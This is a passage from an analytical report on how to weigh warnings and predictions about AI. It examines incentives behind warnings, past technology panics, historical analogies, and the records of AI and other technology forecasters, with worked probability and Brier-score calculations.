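new odds of danger = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real) / (chance of the warning if it isn't)

A company's motive to sound important makes its warning of a catastrophe less informative, but doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. For example, with invented numbers, someone might give the catastrophe a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the company has a 90% chance of issuing a warning when the danger is real and a 60% chance when it isn't, its warning multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the probability to about 14%. If scientists with nothing to gain have a 50% chance of speaking up when the danger is real and a 10% chance when it isn't, their warning multiplies the odds by 5 and raises the probability from 10% to about 36%. A company's warning would be evidence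 against the danger only if companies were more likely to warn when the danger wasn't real.

Some of the warnings do come from people who seem to have gained little by giving them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. In September 2026 he called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". Hinton may still overrate the importance of a technology he spent his career on, but a commercial motive doesn't explain his warning well. Ball points out that few cognitive scientists share Hinton's suspicion that today's AI is conscious, though a machine doesn't have to be conscious to be dangerous.

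It is easiest to judge how much a speaker's interests matter when someone also checks the claim itself. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* examines both for the idea that America must beat China to advanced AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Donald Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". In 2018 Zuckerberg had told senators that restricting American work on face recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. *Transformer* allows that some of the people who talk about the race sincerely believe in it, but argues that the story may misrepresent what China is trying to do with AI. Only that last argument bears on whether the story is true, and it does not depend on who profits.

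### Fears that fade

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes how societies respond to new media. People start to worry about what a new technology is doing to a vulnerable group, usually children, and politicians ask scientists for an answer. The scientists start almost from scratch, because nobody has built on the research into the previous technology, and before they reach firm conclusions people have begun to worry about something newer. Orben's point is that fears can fade before research has shown whether they were justified, although writers often cite the cycle as evidence that they were groundless.

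Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* uses the history of panics much more confidently. It draws on *Techlashed*, an interactive timeline that Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University built partly with AI, and picks nine scares running from writing to social media. *Dossier* argues that the technology became part of ordinary life every time, and that AI probably will too. Here are five of the nine, with a rough judgement of whether people got what they feared:

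| Technology | What people feared | Whether it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Loss of memory, and only the appearance of wisdom | Probably in part, since people who can look things up memorise less |
| Printing press | Too much information and corrupted morals | In part. Literacy and science spread, but the Reformation also led to long religious wars |
| Bicycle | A disfiguring "bicycle face" | No |
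| Kodak camera | Strangers taking photographs without permission | Yes, and American lawyers began to argue for a right to privacy |
| Video games | Violent delinquents | Research hasn't confirmed it |

The table shows that a technology can become ordinary even when people were right to worry about it. Strangers do photograph us, for example, and we have partly got used to it and partly changed the law. Some of *Dossier*'s readers replied that the most recent technologies on its list were still damaging families. None of the fears in the table was of human extinction, so the list is more relevant to the fear of AI-generated slop than to the fear that AI will kill everyone.

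Lists of this kind also leave out the warnings that came true. In the 1920s public health experts warned against putting lead in petrol, and the lead went on to harm children for most of the century. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and a decade later researchers reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Even if 20 out of every 100 warnings about new technology were correct, a list of only the failures would include none of them. A warning that leads people to prevent the harm can also look like a false alarm afterwards.

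Even if we accept the nine scares as a fair sample, they don't offer that much reassurance. Laplace's rule of succession, which predicted the flips of a biased coin earlier, gives the next warning a chance of

(0 + 1) / (0 + 9 + 2) = 1/11 ≈ 9%

of coming true after nine false alarms. It would take 99 false alarms to bring this down to about 1%. The rule treats all of the cases as alike, and whether AI is like a bicycle is the very thing in dispute. People also can't observe a true warning of extinction and then add it to a list, so a record made by survivors would contain only false alarms whatever the danger had been.

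A TechCentral.ie column gives examples closer to AI. In 1986 the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler described how tiny machines that copied themselves might consume all life on Earth, a scenario he called "grey goo". By 2004 he wished he had never coined the phrase. The column also recalls that Alan Turing told BBC listeners to expect machines to take control. So warnings from the makers of a technology aren't completely new, but it is new for so many people to give them while building the systems.

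The Royal Society's response to grey goo is a good example of how to dismiss a scare. After grey goo became a media event in Britain, the society looked into it and concluded that the scenario lay too far in the future to concern regulators. It based this on what nanotechnology could do, not on the earlier panic about the telegraph. *TechCentral.ie* also cites research by George Gaskell of the London School of Economics, who found that the amount of media coverage predicted public fear better than the actual risk did. This is a good reason not to judge the danger of AI by how frightened or calm people are.

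### Tooze on the comfort of history

In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze asks why people reach for history at all. He accepts that their comparisons are often fruitful, but he sees the same pattern in most of them. People start out uncertain, look for a precedent, and arrive at a story with a reassuring ending, which he thinks consoles them all the more because they leave it unsaid. Calling the present an interregnum implies that a new order is on its way, and saying that China is in a middle-income trap implies that its growth will stop and the familiar ranking of countries will return.

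His evidence is what people choose to mention. They talk about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, much more than about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they warn of a new fascism more readily than of another Holocaust. He suspects people wouldn't bring these stories up so lightly if they ended in nightmares. He concedes that a consoling story can help rally allies for a fight they might win. The risk is that they underestimate both the danger and how new the situation is: "You think you are in Alien v. Predator and then Hannibal Lecter walks in." In *What times are these?*, he describes a similar reaction to a Berlin panel on crisis and transformation. He felt like a mad uncle crying fire while sensible people proposed measures based on old promises, such as municipal socialism.

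Tooze's main example is the Trump administration's comparison of its AI programme, the Genesis Mission, with the Manhattan Project. In an article for the *Financial Times*, he answers that the original was a model of state-run industrial policy, whereas AI grew out of Silicon Valley and now depends on Wall Street as well. He says the people in charge of AI are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, and that the stock market wouldn't have crashed if the government had stopped the Manhattan Project. He acknowledges that nuclear-age contractors worked to keep Washington alarmed and the money flowing, but he thinks private finance has a power over AI that it never had over the bomb.

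He also reports that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risks, people immediately suspected them of spreading panic to get rules that would protect their position. Tooze takes the financial interests as seriously as Ball does, but concludes that the danger may be greater than people think. The same financial facts can support either scepticism or alarm, because a company that can't afford to stop is more worrying if its technology is dangerous.

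Tooze is less convincing when he suggests that historical analogies generally console. People often compare the present with the summer of 1914, and that comparison is not comforting. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) uses the nuclear comparison to frighten his readers. He still partly fits Tooze's pattern, because he wants the kind of doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War, which implies that people have managed such a problem before. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* draws a different lesson from the Manhattan Project, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a responsibility to use it. It also compares today's AI leaders with Herman Kahn, the strategist who calculated that a nuclear war might kill 160 million Americans and assured his readers that most survivors could still live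 normal and happy lives.

An analogy can also mislead without comforting anyone. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are steering AI policy off course. But without history there would be very little to go on. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) grants that it is somewhat odd to look to the past for guidance on a radically new technology, since by definition nobody has seen it before. He still expects to learn something from earlier radical technologies if people look at enough of them. Writers on AI rely heavily on the example of electrification, whose benefits came late. Krugman would give equal weight to the boom after the Second World War, which was not driven by a radical new technology, and to the boom in information technology, which ran out after about ten years.

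In *Two-way street*, a speech about monetary policy, Taylor, an economic historian at the Bank of England, suggests a way to use such cases. He says history is the only record of how economies behave outside the narrow range of recent experience, and advises policymakers to look for mechanisms instead of superficial resemblances. Tooze's remark about the stock market uses history much as Taylor recommends. Tooze identifies what made the Manhattan Project easy to stop and finds that AI lacks that feature, a difference he needed the comparison to find.

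## How predictions about AI have turned out

Critics who say that claims about AI are nothing new can usually list failed predictions. But sceptics have made predictions too, and a fair comparison covers what each side said would happen, by when, and what did happen.

Many predictions about AI are too vague to check. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasts are often too imprecise for anyone to judge their accuracy. The claim that AI will change medicine gives no date, as does the claim that machines will never really understand anything, which also gives no test for understanding.

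Lists of failures can also mislead. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) covers 23 people whose deadlines for AI had passed unmet by August 2026, and all but one of them had expected too much too soon. Like the list of technology panics, it leaves out the predictions that came true. It is also more likely to include enthusiasts than sceptics, because enthusiasts set earlier deadlines. Someone who expects a breakthrough in 2050 can be wrong today only if it has already happened.

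### Deadlines that passed

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who helped to found AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after the prediction.

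The prediction about a theorem is harder to judge. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for about sixty years, but few people outside algebra had heard of it. If "important" is read strictly, the prediction came true only in 2026, 58 years late.

Simon went further in 1965 and wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. They were not capable of this in 1985 and still are not, since no robot can do the work of a plumber or a nurse. Of the early forecasts, Simon's most resembles today's predictions of AGI, so its failure is the most relevant to them.

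In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI did become good at finding particular abnormalities in scans, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and in 2025 American radiology programmes offered a record number of training places. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This defends his forecast better than his advice, because a student who followed the advice in 2016 would have given up a career in which demand was still growing ten years later.

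### Always twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of such forecasts. It uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range and the median expert's answer if it came from a survey.

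About a third of the predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead (21 of the 62 that the study classed as expert, and 13 of the other 33). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They had expected this, because people learn to judge well when they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever received that feedback.

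They also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The data didn't support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's life expectancy.

The comparison between experts and others doesn't hold up either. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet. The column that Armstrong and Sotala took to identify experts actually recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, among others, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

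| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups together | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The difference doesn't show that AGI researchers know more than the others, because people who think AGI is near are more likely to choose to work on it. Armstrong still found that every group except the last tended to favour dates 10 to 25 years away.

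People often cite this cluster as evidence that AI is always twenty years away, but only 15 of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012, and most of the rest hadn't reached their dates. A forecast that never gets any closer does look unresponsive to evidence, but it can still come true. If AGI arrives in 2030, someone who said in 2010 that it was twenty years away will have been right, using the same rule of thumb that was wrong in 1960.

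Muehlhauser (2016) examined the common view that AI has gone through repeated rounds of hype, so we should discount today's forecasts. He found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and about 1973, and that people now tend to exaggerate how much there was even then. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about selling expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists.

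Simon's predictions failed, but they are weak evidence of what the field as a whole believed. In the early 1970s, Donald Michie asked several dozen computer scientists when human-level AI would arrive, and most of them correctly expected it to take more than forty years. Armstrong and Sotala's method counts a survey like Michie's as one prediction, which gives dozens of cautious researchers the same weight as one confident journalist.

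### Kurzweil's marks

Unlike most enthusiasts, Kurzweil has made many dated predictions. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described the world of 2009, 2019 and 2029 in detail. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, together 86%.

Others gave Kurzweil's predictions much lower marks. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes his predictions for 2009 as a case study. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong judged only about half of them true or mostly true. Kurzweil had expected, for example, that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to their computers. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half of them false.

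Getting half right is respectable for detailed predictions made ten years ahead, but less so if many of them were easy. In 1999 it was fairly safe to predict that computers would get smaller and more portable. Kurzweil's accuracy also fell as he looked further ahead, which is a reason to doubt his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. However, 2029 looked absurdly early to most people in 1999, and many AI researchers now think it is about right. That forecast, his most famous, may therefore turn out to be more accurate than the ones he made about everyday gadgets.

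### What sceptics said AI couldn't do

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known critic of the early forecasts. In 1965 he pointed out that chess programs couldn't yet play even at amateur level, and he argued that good players rely on a sense of the whole position that nobody could reduce to rules. Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him. Dreyfus replied that he had only been describing the programs of 1965. That is fair, but his general argument implied that computers would struggle to play like masters. Deep Blue later played at that level without such a sense of the position, by examining about 200 million positions a second.

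When Simon and Newell's deadline passed in 1968, Dreyfus was much closer to the truth than they were. He saw that the methods of the day would disappoint, but he wrongly assumed that a machine would have to play chess the way people do.

Noam Chomsky made a similar mistake in March 2023, when he and two colleagues argued in the *New York Times* that programs such as ChatGPT rest on a flawed conception of language. They suggested, for example, that such a program might take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can reason with him. Readers tried the sentence on ChatGPT and got the right explanation. Chomsky's broader claim, that these programs can't really explain anything, has no deadline or agreed test, so nobody can score it.

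A year earlier the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published an essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that larger models wouldn't reason reliably, and that researchers should combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules as ordinary software does. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later. The title was badly wrong as a forecast of progress, and Williams thinks it is irresponsible for sceptics to make such confident claims now. But Marcus was partly right about methods. Many of the best systems today write and run ordinary programs as they work, and the most striking mathematical results of 2026 depend on symbolic software to check them.

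In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that an AI system would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Williams recalls that the superforecasters put it at 2.3%, and it happened in July 2025. Experts did only slightly better, at 8.6%.

A forecast of 2.3% for something that happens gets a Brier score of

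(0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

where 1 is the worst possible score and a forecast of 50% always gets 0.25. One such miss might just be bad luck, because events with a 2.3% chance do happen about once in 43 times. But the superforecasters also gave low probabilities to what happened on other AI benchmarks in the tournament. Bad luck doesn't explain several misses in the same direction very well. They had probably relied on a base rate from years when progress was slower.

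### The mathematics of 2025 and 2026

Even people who took AI seriously underestimated how quickly it would improve at mathematics. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. The mathematician Terence Tao expected that AI would not solve the hardest ones for at least several years. In July 2025 Epoch added an even harder set, Tier 4, and the best model scored about 5% on it. Fourteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

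The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. This change explains very little of the rise. Even if errors were equally common in Tier 4 and made every affected problem impossible to solve, the best model of July 2025 would have solved about 9% of the 29 sound problems.

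AI companies next turned from benchmarks, whose answers are already known, to problems that nobody had solved. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down under these equations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof by one of the company's internal systems that such a flow can break down.

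OpenAI released the proof as a paper and in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. In late November, HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* still described the proof as apparently correct but not fully vetted.

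The achievement is also less surprising than it sounds, because people were close to a solution themselves. Martin Hairer, a mathematician in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone had agreed this would be the next of the seven to be solved. Two of the people working on it, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, announced a stronger result on 20 November.

Alpöge's other announcement that day was much more surprising. He had worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859 and which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is

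ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, it equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is 1/2.

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code and no conventional paper. A day later the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof and declared "full confidence" in it, in a joint statement that appears in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, matches their checks to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted the week before:

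- Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step?

A flaw in the kernel could let a false proof through, so the checkers ran the proof through several separate programs. Two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. This checking doesn't require anyone to trust Claude. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

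The Riemann proof is almost certainly correct, but IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that as of December no journal had published a full account that people could read. The Clay institute hadn't decided whether to award the prize, and its president said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that nobody yet fully understands the proof.

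Alpöge had guided Claude for months, but he wrote that it "far outpaced" him near the end, and he admitted that he hadn't mastered all the mathematics. On the same day, a rival proof appeared, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft, and mathematicians are still working through it. If the proof is sound, people will have reached the result without AI at about the same time.

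The result makes a distinction in Armstrong and Sotala's study look less firm than it did in 2012. They separated progress that comes from "grind", meaning lots of work and money, from progress that needs new insights, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needed one. They argued that people can forecast grind fairly well but not when an insight will come, so anyone who extrapolates from computing power to human-level AI must first show that reaching it requires no new insights. In 2026 a model that had come largely from more computing, more data and a great deal of engineering supplied much of the insight for the Riemann hypothesis.

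Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, in which case AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Where the sceptics were right

Sceptics have done best on forecasts about the physical world and about work where mistakes have serious consequences. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who published dated predictions in January 2018 and scores himself every year, correctly predicted that driverless cars would spread much more slowly than their makers promised. Waymo began offering the public rides without a driver in part of Phoenix in 2020, but it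 didn't open its San Francisco service to everyone until 2024. Although the technology works, most people still live in places where they can't use it.

Sceptics who said that AI couldn't yet do a task reliably have a much better record than those who said that it couldn't do the task at all, who have often been proved wrong within a year or two. Many jobs require reliability. A car that drives well 99% of the time, for example, is no use as a taxi. Marcus and others warned early on that language models would remain unreliable, and Narayanan's group later found that the reliability of AI agents had improved far less than their accuracy.

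Patrick Levermore (2023) found a similar split when he checked the forecasts in a 2016 survey of AI researchers. AI had progressed faster than they had predicted in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. He thought the researchers had been broadly right about which areas would advance fastest. Their errors were mostly about the speed of progress.

### The forecasters of the present boom

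Daniel Kokotajlo has a better record than most. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a year-by-year scenario of AI up to 2026, which Williams says has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo expected chatbots to become popular but remain unreliable, and companies to build assistants by combining many calls to large language models. His predictions about AI's effects on society were less accurate. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, but nothing on that scale has happened.

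"AI 2027", which he wrote with others in April 2025, has had less time to fail. Early in 2026 he and his colleague Eli Lifland graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on the measures they could check had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario allows 32 months from its publication to superintelligence at the end of 2027, and at 65% of the pace this would take

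32 / 0.65 ≈ 49 months

which means the spring of 2029. They were marking their own work, as Kurzweil did, but they gave themselves a lower mark. The calculation also assumes that the pace stays the same, whereas METR has since found much faster progress at Anthropic.

The scenario's most important predictions, that AI will take over AI research and that superintelligence will follow within months, are still untested. The success of Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts is a good reason to take these predictions seriously, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because those forecasts were about the gradual improvement of a technology that already existed.

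Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how quickly even a well-informed prediction can become outdated. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below roughly 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by 5 March Cotra had published *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, which raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours. She pointed out that, of the 19 tasks that take people longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time, though only four reliably. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months would require the horizon to double about every 3.3 months.

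Cotra gave up her January forecast before events had proved it wrong. They may never do so, because her median was 24 hours and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, a problem she had expected. She also wondered whether the time horizon is still a meaningful measure for work that takes weeks, because people can usually divide a long project into shorter tasks. If AI systems could do that too, one that handled 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size moving, with some copies managing the others. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

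### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts for AGI and related milestones run from 2027 to the middle of the century. In July 2026, about 1,800 people were forecasting "weakly general" AI on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, and about 1,900 were forecasting the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters in spring 2026. The table compares these groups' median dates with two individual forecasts from earlier in this report.

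| Forecaster | What they are forecasting | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's research | Mid-2027 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Expert panel | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Part of the spread comes from differing definitions. Metaculus's question on weakly general AI requires a single system that can pass several tests, including a conversation test and a mathematics exam. Its later question also requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car, and robotics is the field where AI has lagged behind forecasts. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one could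 delay AGI by years.

Because of the condition in the last two rows, the panel's median date understates its doubt. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and half of that chance falls before 2050, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%.

Past predictions give some guidance on adjusting these dates. In 2022, superforecasters expected much slower progress in mathematics than occurred, and the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a good reason to expect earlier dates for tasks whose results a computer can check, including parts of AI research. Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Musk's about robotaxis were premature, which is an equally good reason to expect later dates for whole occupations and for anything that has to work in the physical world without supervision.

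## How predictions about other technologies have turned out

Most forecasts of human-level AI haven't reached their dates yet, so we can't learn much from them about how often such forecasts come true. People have been forecasting other technologies for much longer, and several researchers have checked large collections of old predictions and counted how many were right.

### Counting hits and misses

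In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one they found baffling. About 45 of the hundred had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. Cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers in business were among the best rated, while human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

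About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, a far higher share than in other fields. Albright thinks this is because the underlying trends lasted. As components became cheaper, more people could afford to experiment with them, which led to further improvements. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, adds that anyone who extrapolated from the progress of the mid-1960s would have overestimated change in materials, transport, medicine and everyday life, and underestimated it only in electronics. AI depends on the same trends in computing, so the overall success rate of 45% may understate how often forecasts of AI's capabilities will be right.

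Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2017) considered a more charitable reading, on which they only meant that each innovation was fairly likely. But they also gave a list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1, or 17% to 83%. They must therefore have put the main hundred above 83%. If they gave each one 90% and 45% came true, their average Brier score was

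0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

They would have scored 0.25, which is much better, by giving every innovation a 50% chance.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found a similar success rate. Fewer than half of the predictions it examined, all made by Americans, had come true or were on the way to doing so. Specialists did no better in their own fields than anyone else. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so sceptics can't claim to be more reliable just because they expect less change.

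*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time span made a statistically significant difference, with quantitative methods more accurate than qualitative ones and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Forecasters overestimated the time an event would take about as often as they underestimated it. This finding probably leaves out the worst cases of optimism, because an event that never happened has no date to compare with the forecast. Muehlhauser questions the random guesses that the study used as a baseline.

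### "Fine", or 7 per cent

Holden Karnofsky, who believes that AI could make this the most important century in history, wanted to know whether people can say anything useful about the distant future. He commissioned Arb Research to score predictions by the "Big Three" science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because they are famous for their stories and not for being right. Over about eight weeks, the researchers searched roughly a third of the writers' non-fiction and marked each prediction they found as right, wrong or ambiguous. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, judged the writers neither great nor terrible at prediction.

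Asimov was right on 44% of his predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, Clarke on 47% and Heinlein on 32%, leaving out ambiguous cases. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones, and least impressed by Heinlein, who got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right. Karnofsky argues that even if forecasts about AI are no better than Asimov's, they come true often enough to be taken seriously.

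That is reasonable, but most of these predictions had no date, and Arb filled in a typical time span for each writer. The scores are therefore a better measure of whether the predictions had come true by the 2020s than of whether the writers foresaw the timing. Someone deciding how to prepare for AGI also needs to know when it will arrive.

The programmer Dan Luu marked futurists far more harshly. He worked from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing the targets himself, and found that most had been too vague to score or had written about a future that hadn't arrived. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Kurzweil gave himself 86%, and Armstrong's volunteers gave him about half for his 2009 predictions. The markers used different lists of predictions and disagreed about how much credit a nearly correct prediction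 deserved. Futurists tend to mark themselves generously, and Hines, himself a futurist, reports about 67% for his own circle.

Luu found that pessimists did no better than optimists. Paul Ehrlich, for example, wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and when they didn't, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". In Luu's view, people who forecast well know their field in detail and study their own mistakes. His examples are the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his nine predictions right, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who foresaw how important the web browser would become. He admits that he picked these examples from memory, and Yegge was mostly looking only five to ten years ahead. Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's next chief executive, also knew the field, but he said that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

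Overall success rates from 3% to 50% say little unless one knows how hard the predictions were. Comparisons within a single study are more informative, because the same people marked both groups. Karnofsky's figures for the Big Three separate predictions about what technology would be able to do from all the others, which concerned its interaction with the economy or culture. Subtracting one set from the other gives this:

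| Writer | Right about the technology | Right about its interaction with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three did better on the technology. The numbers for Asimov and Heinlein are small, and the scoring involved a lot of judgement. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used a language model to rescore some of Asimov's predictions, and its scores matched Arb's on only seven of ten. But Wise had found the same pattern in much older predictions, where forecasts of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself.

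### Nuclear power

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". He may have been thinking of fusion, and many reactor engineers hoped only to compete with coal. But in the early 1970s American officials expected the country to have about a thousand reactors by 2000, and it ended up with 104.

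Uranium is a cheap fuel, but most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant and paying interest on the loans. Electricity companies would therefore still need to meter their customers' use even if the fuel were free. Suppose a plant costs $6,000 for each kilowatt of capacity, runs 90% of the time and repays its loans over 40 years. Each kilowatt of capacity then produces about 7,900 kilowatt-hours a year. Building and financing the plant adds 3.3 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour at 3% interest and 5.7 cents at 7%.

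The cost of American nuclear reactors rose several-fold, after inflation, between the late 1960s and the late 1980s, although builders usually expect costs to fall as they gain experience. Utilities ordered bigger reactors before they had learned from the smaller ones, and nearly every plant had its own design. Regulators changed the safety rules during construction, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the delays were expensive because interest rates were high. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after 1973, and utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactors.

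France built many copies of a few designs, and by 1990 it got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. So nuclear power could spread quickly, but how far it spread depended on finance, regulation and how well each country organised construction, none of which a physicist in 1954 could have worked out from the properties of uranium.

### The automation alarm of the 1960s

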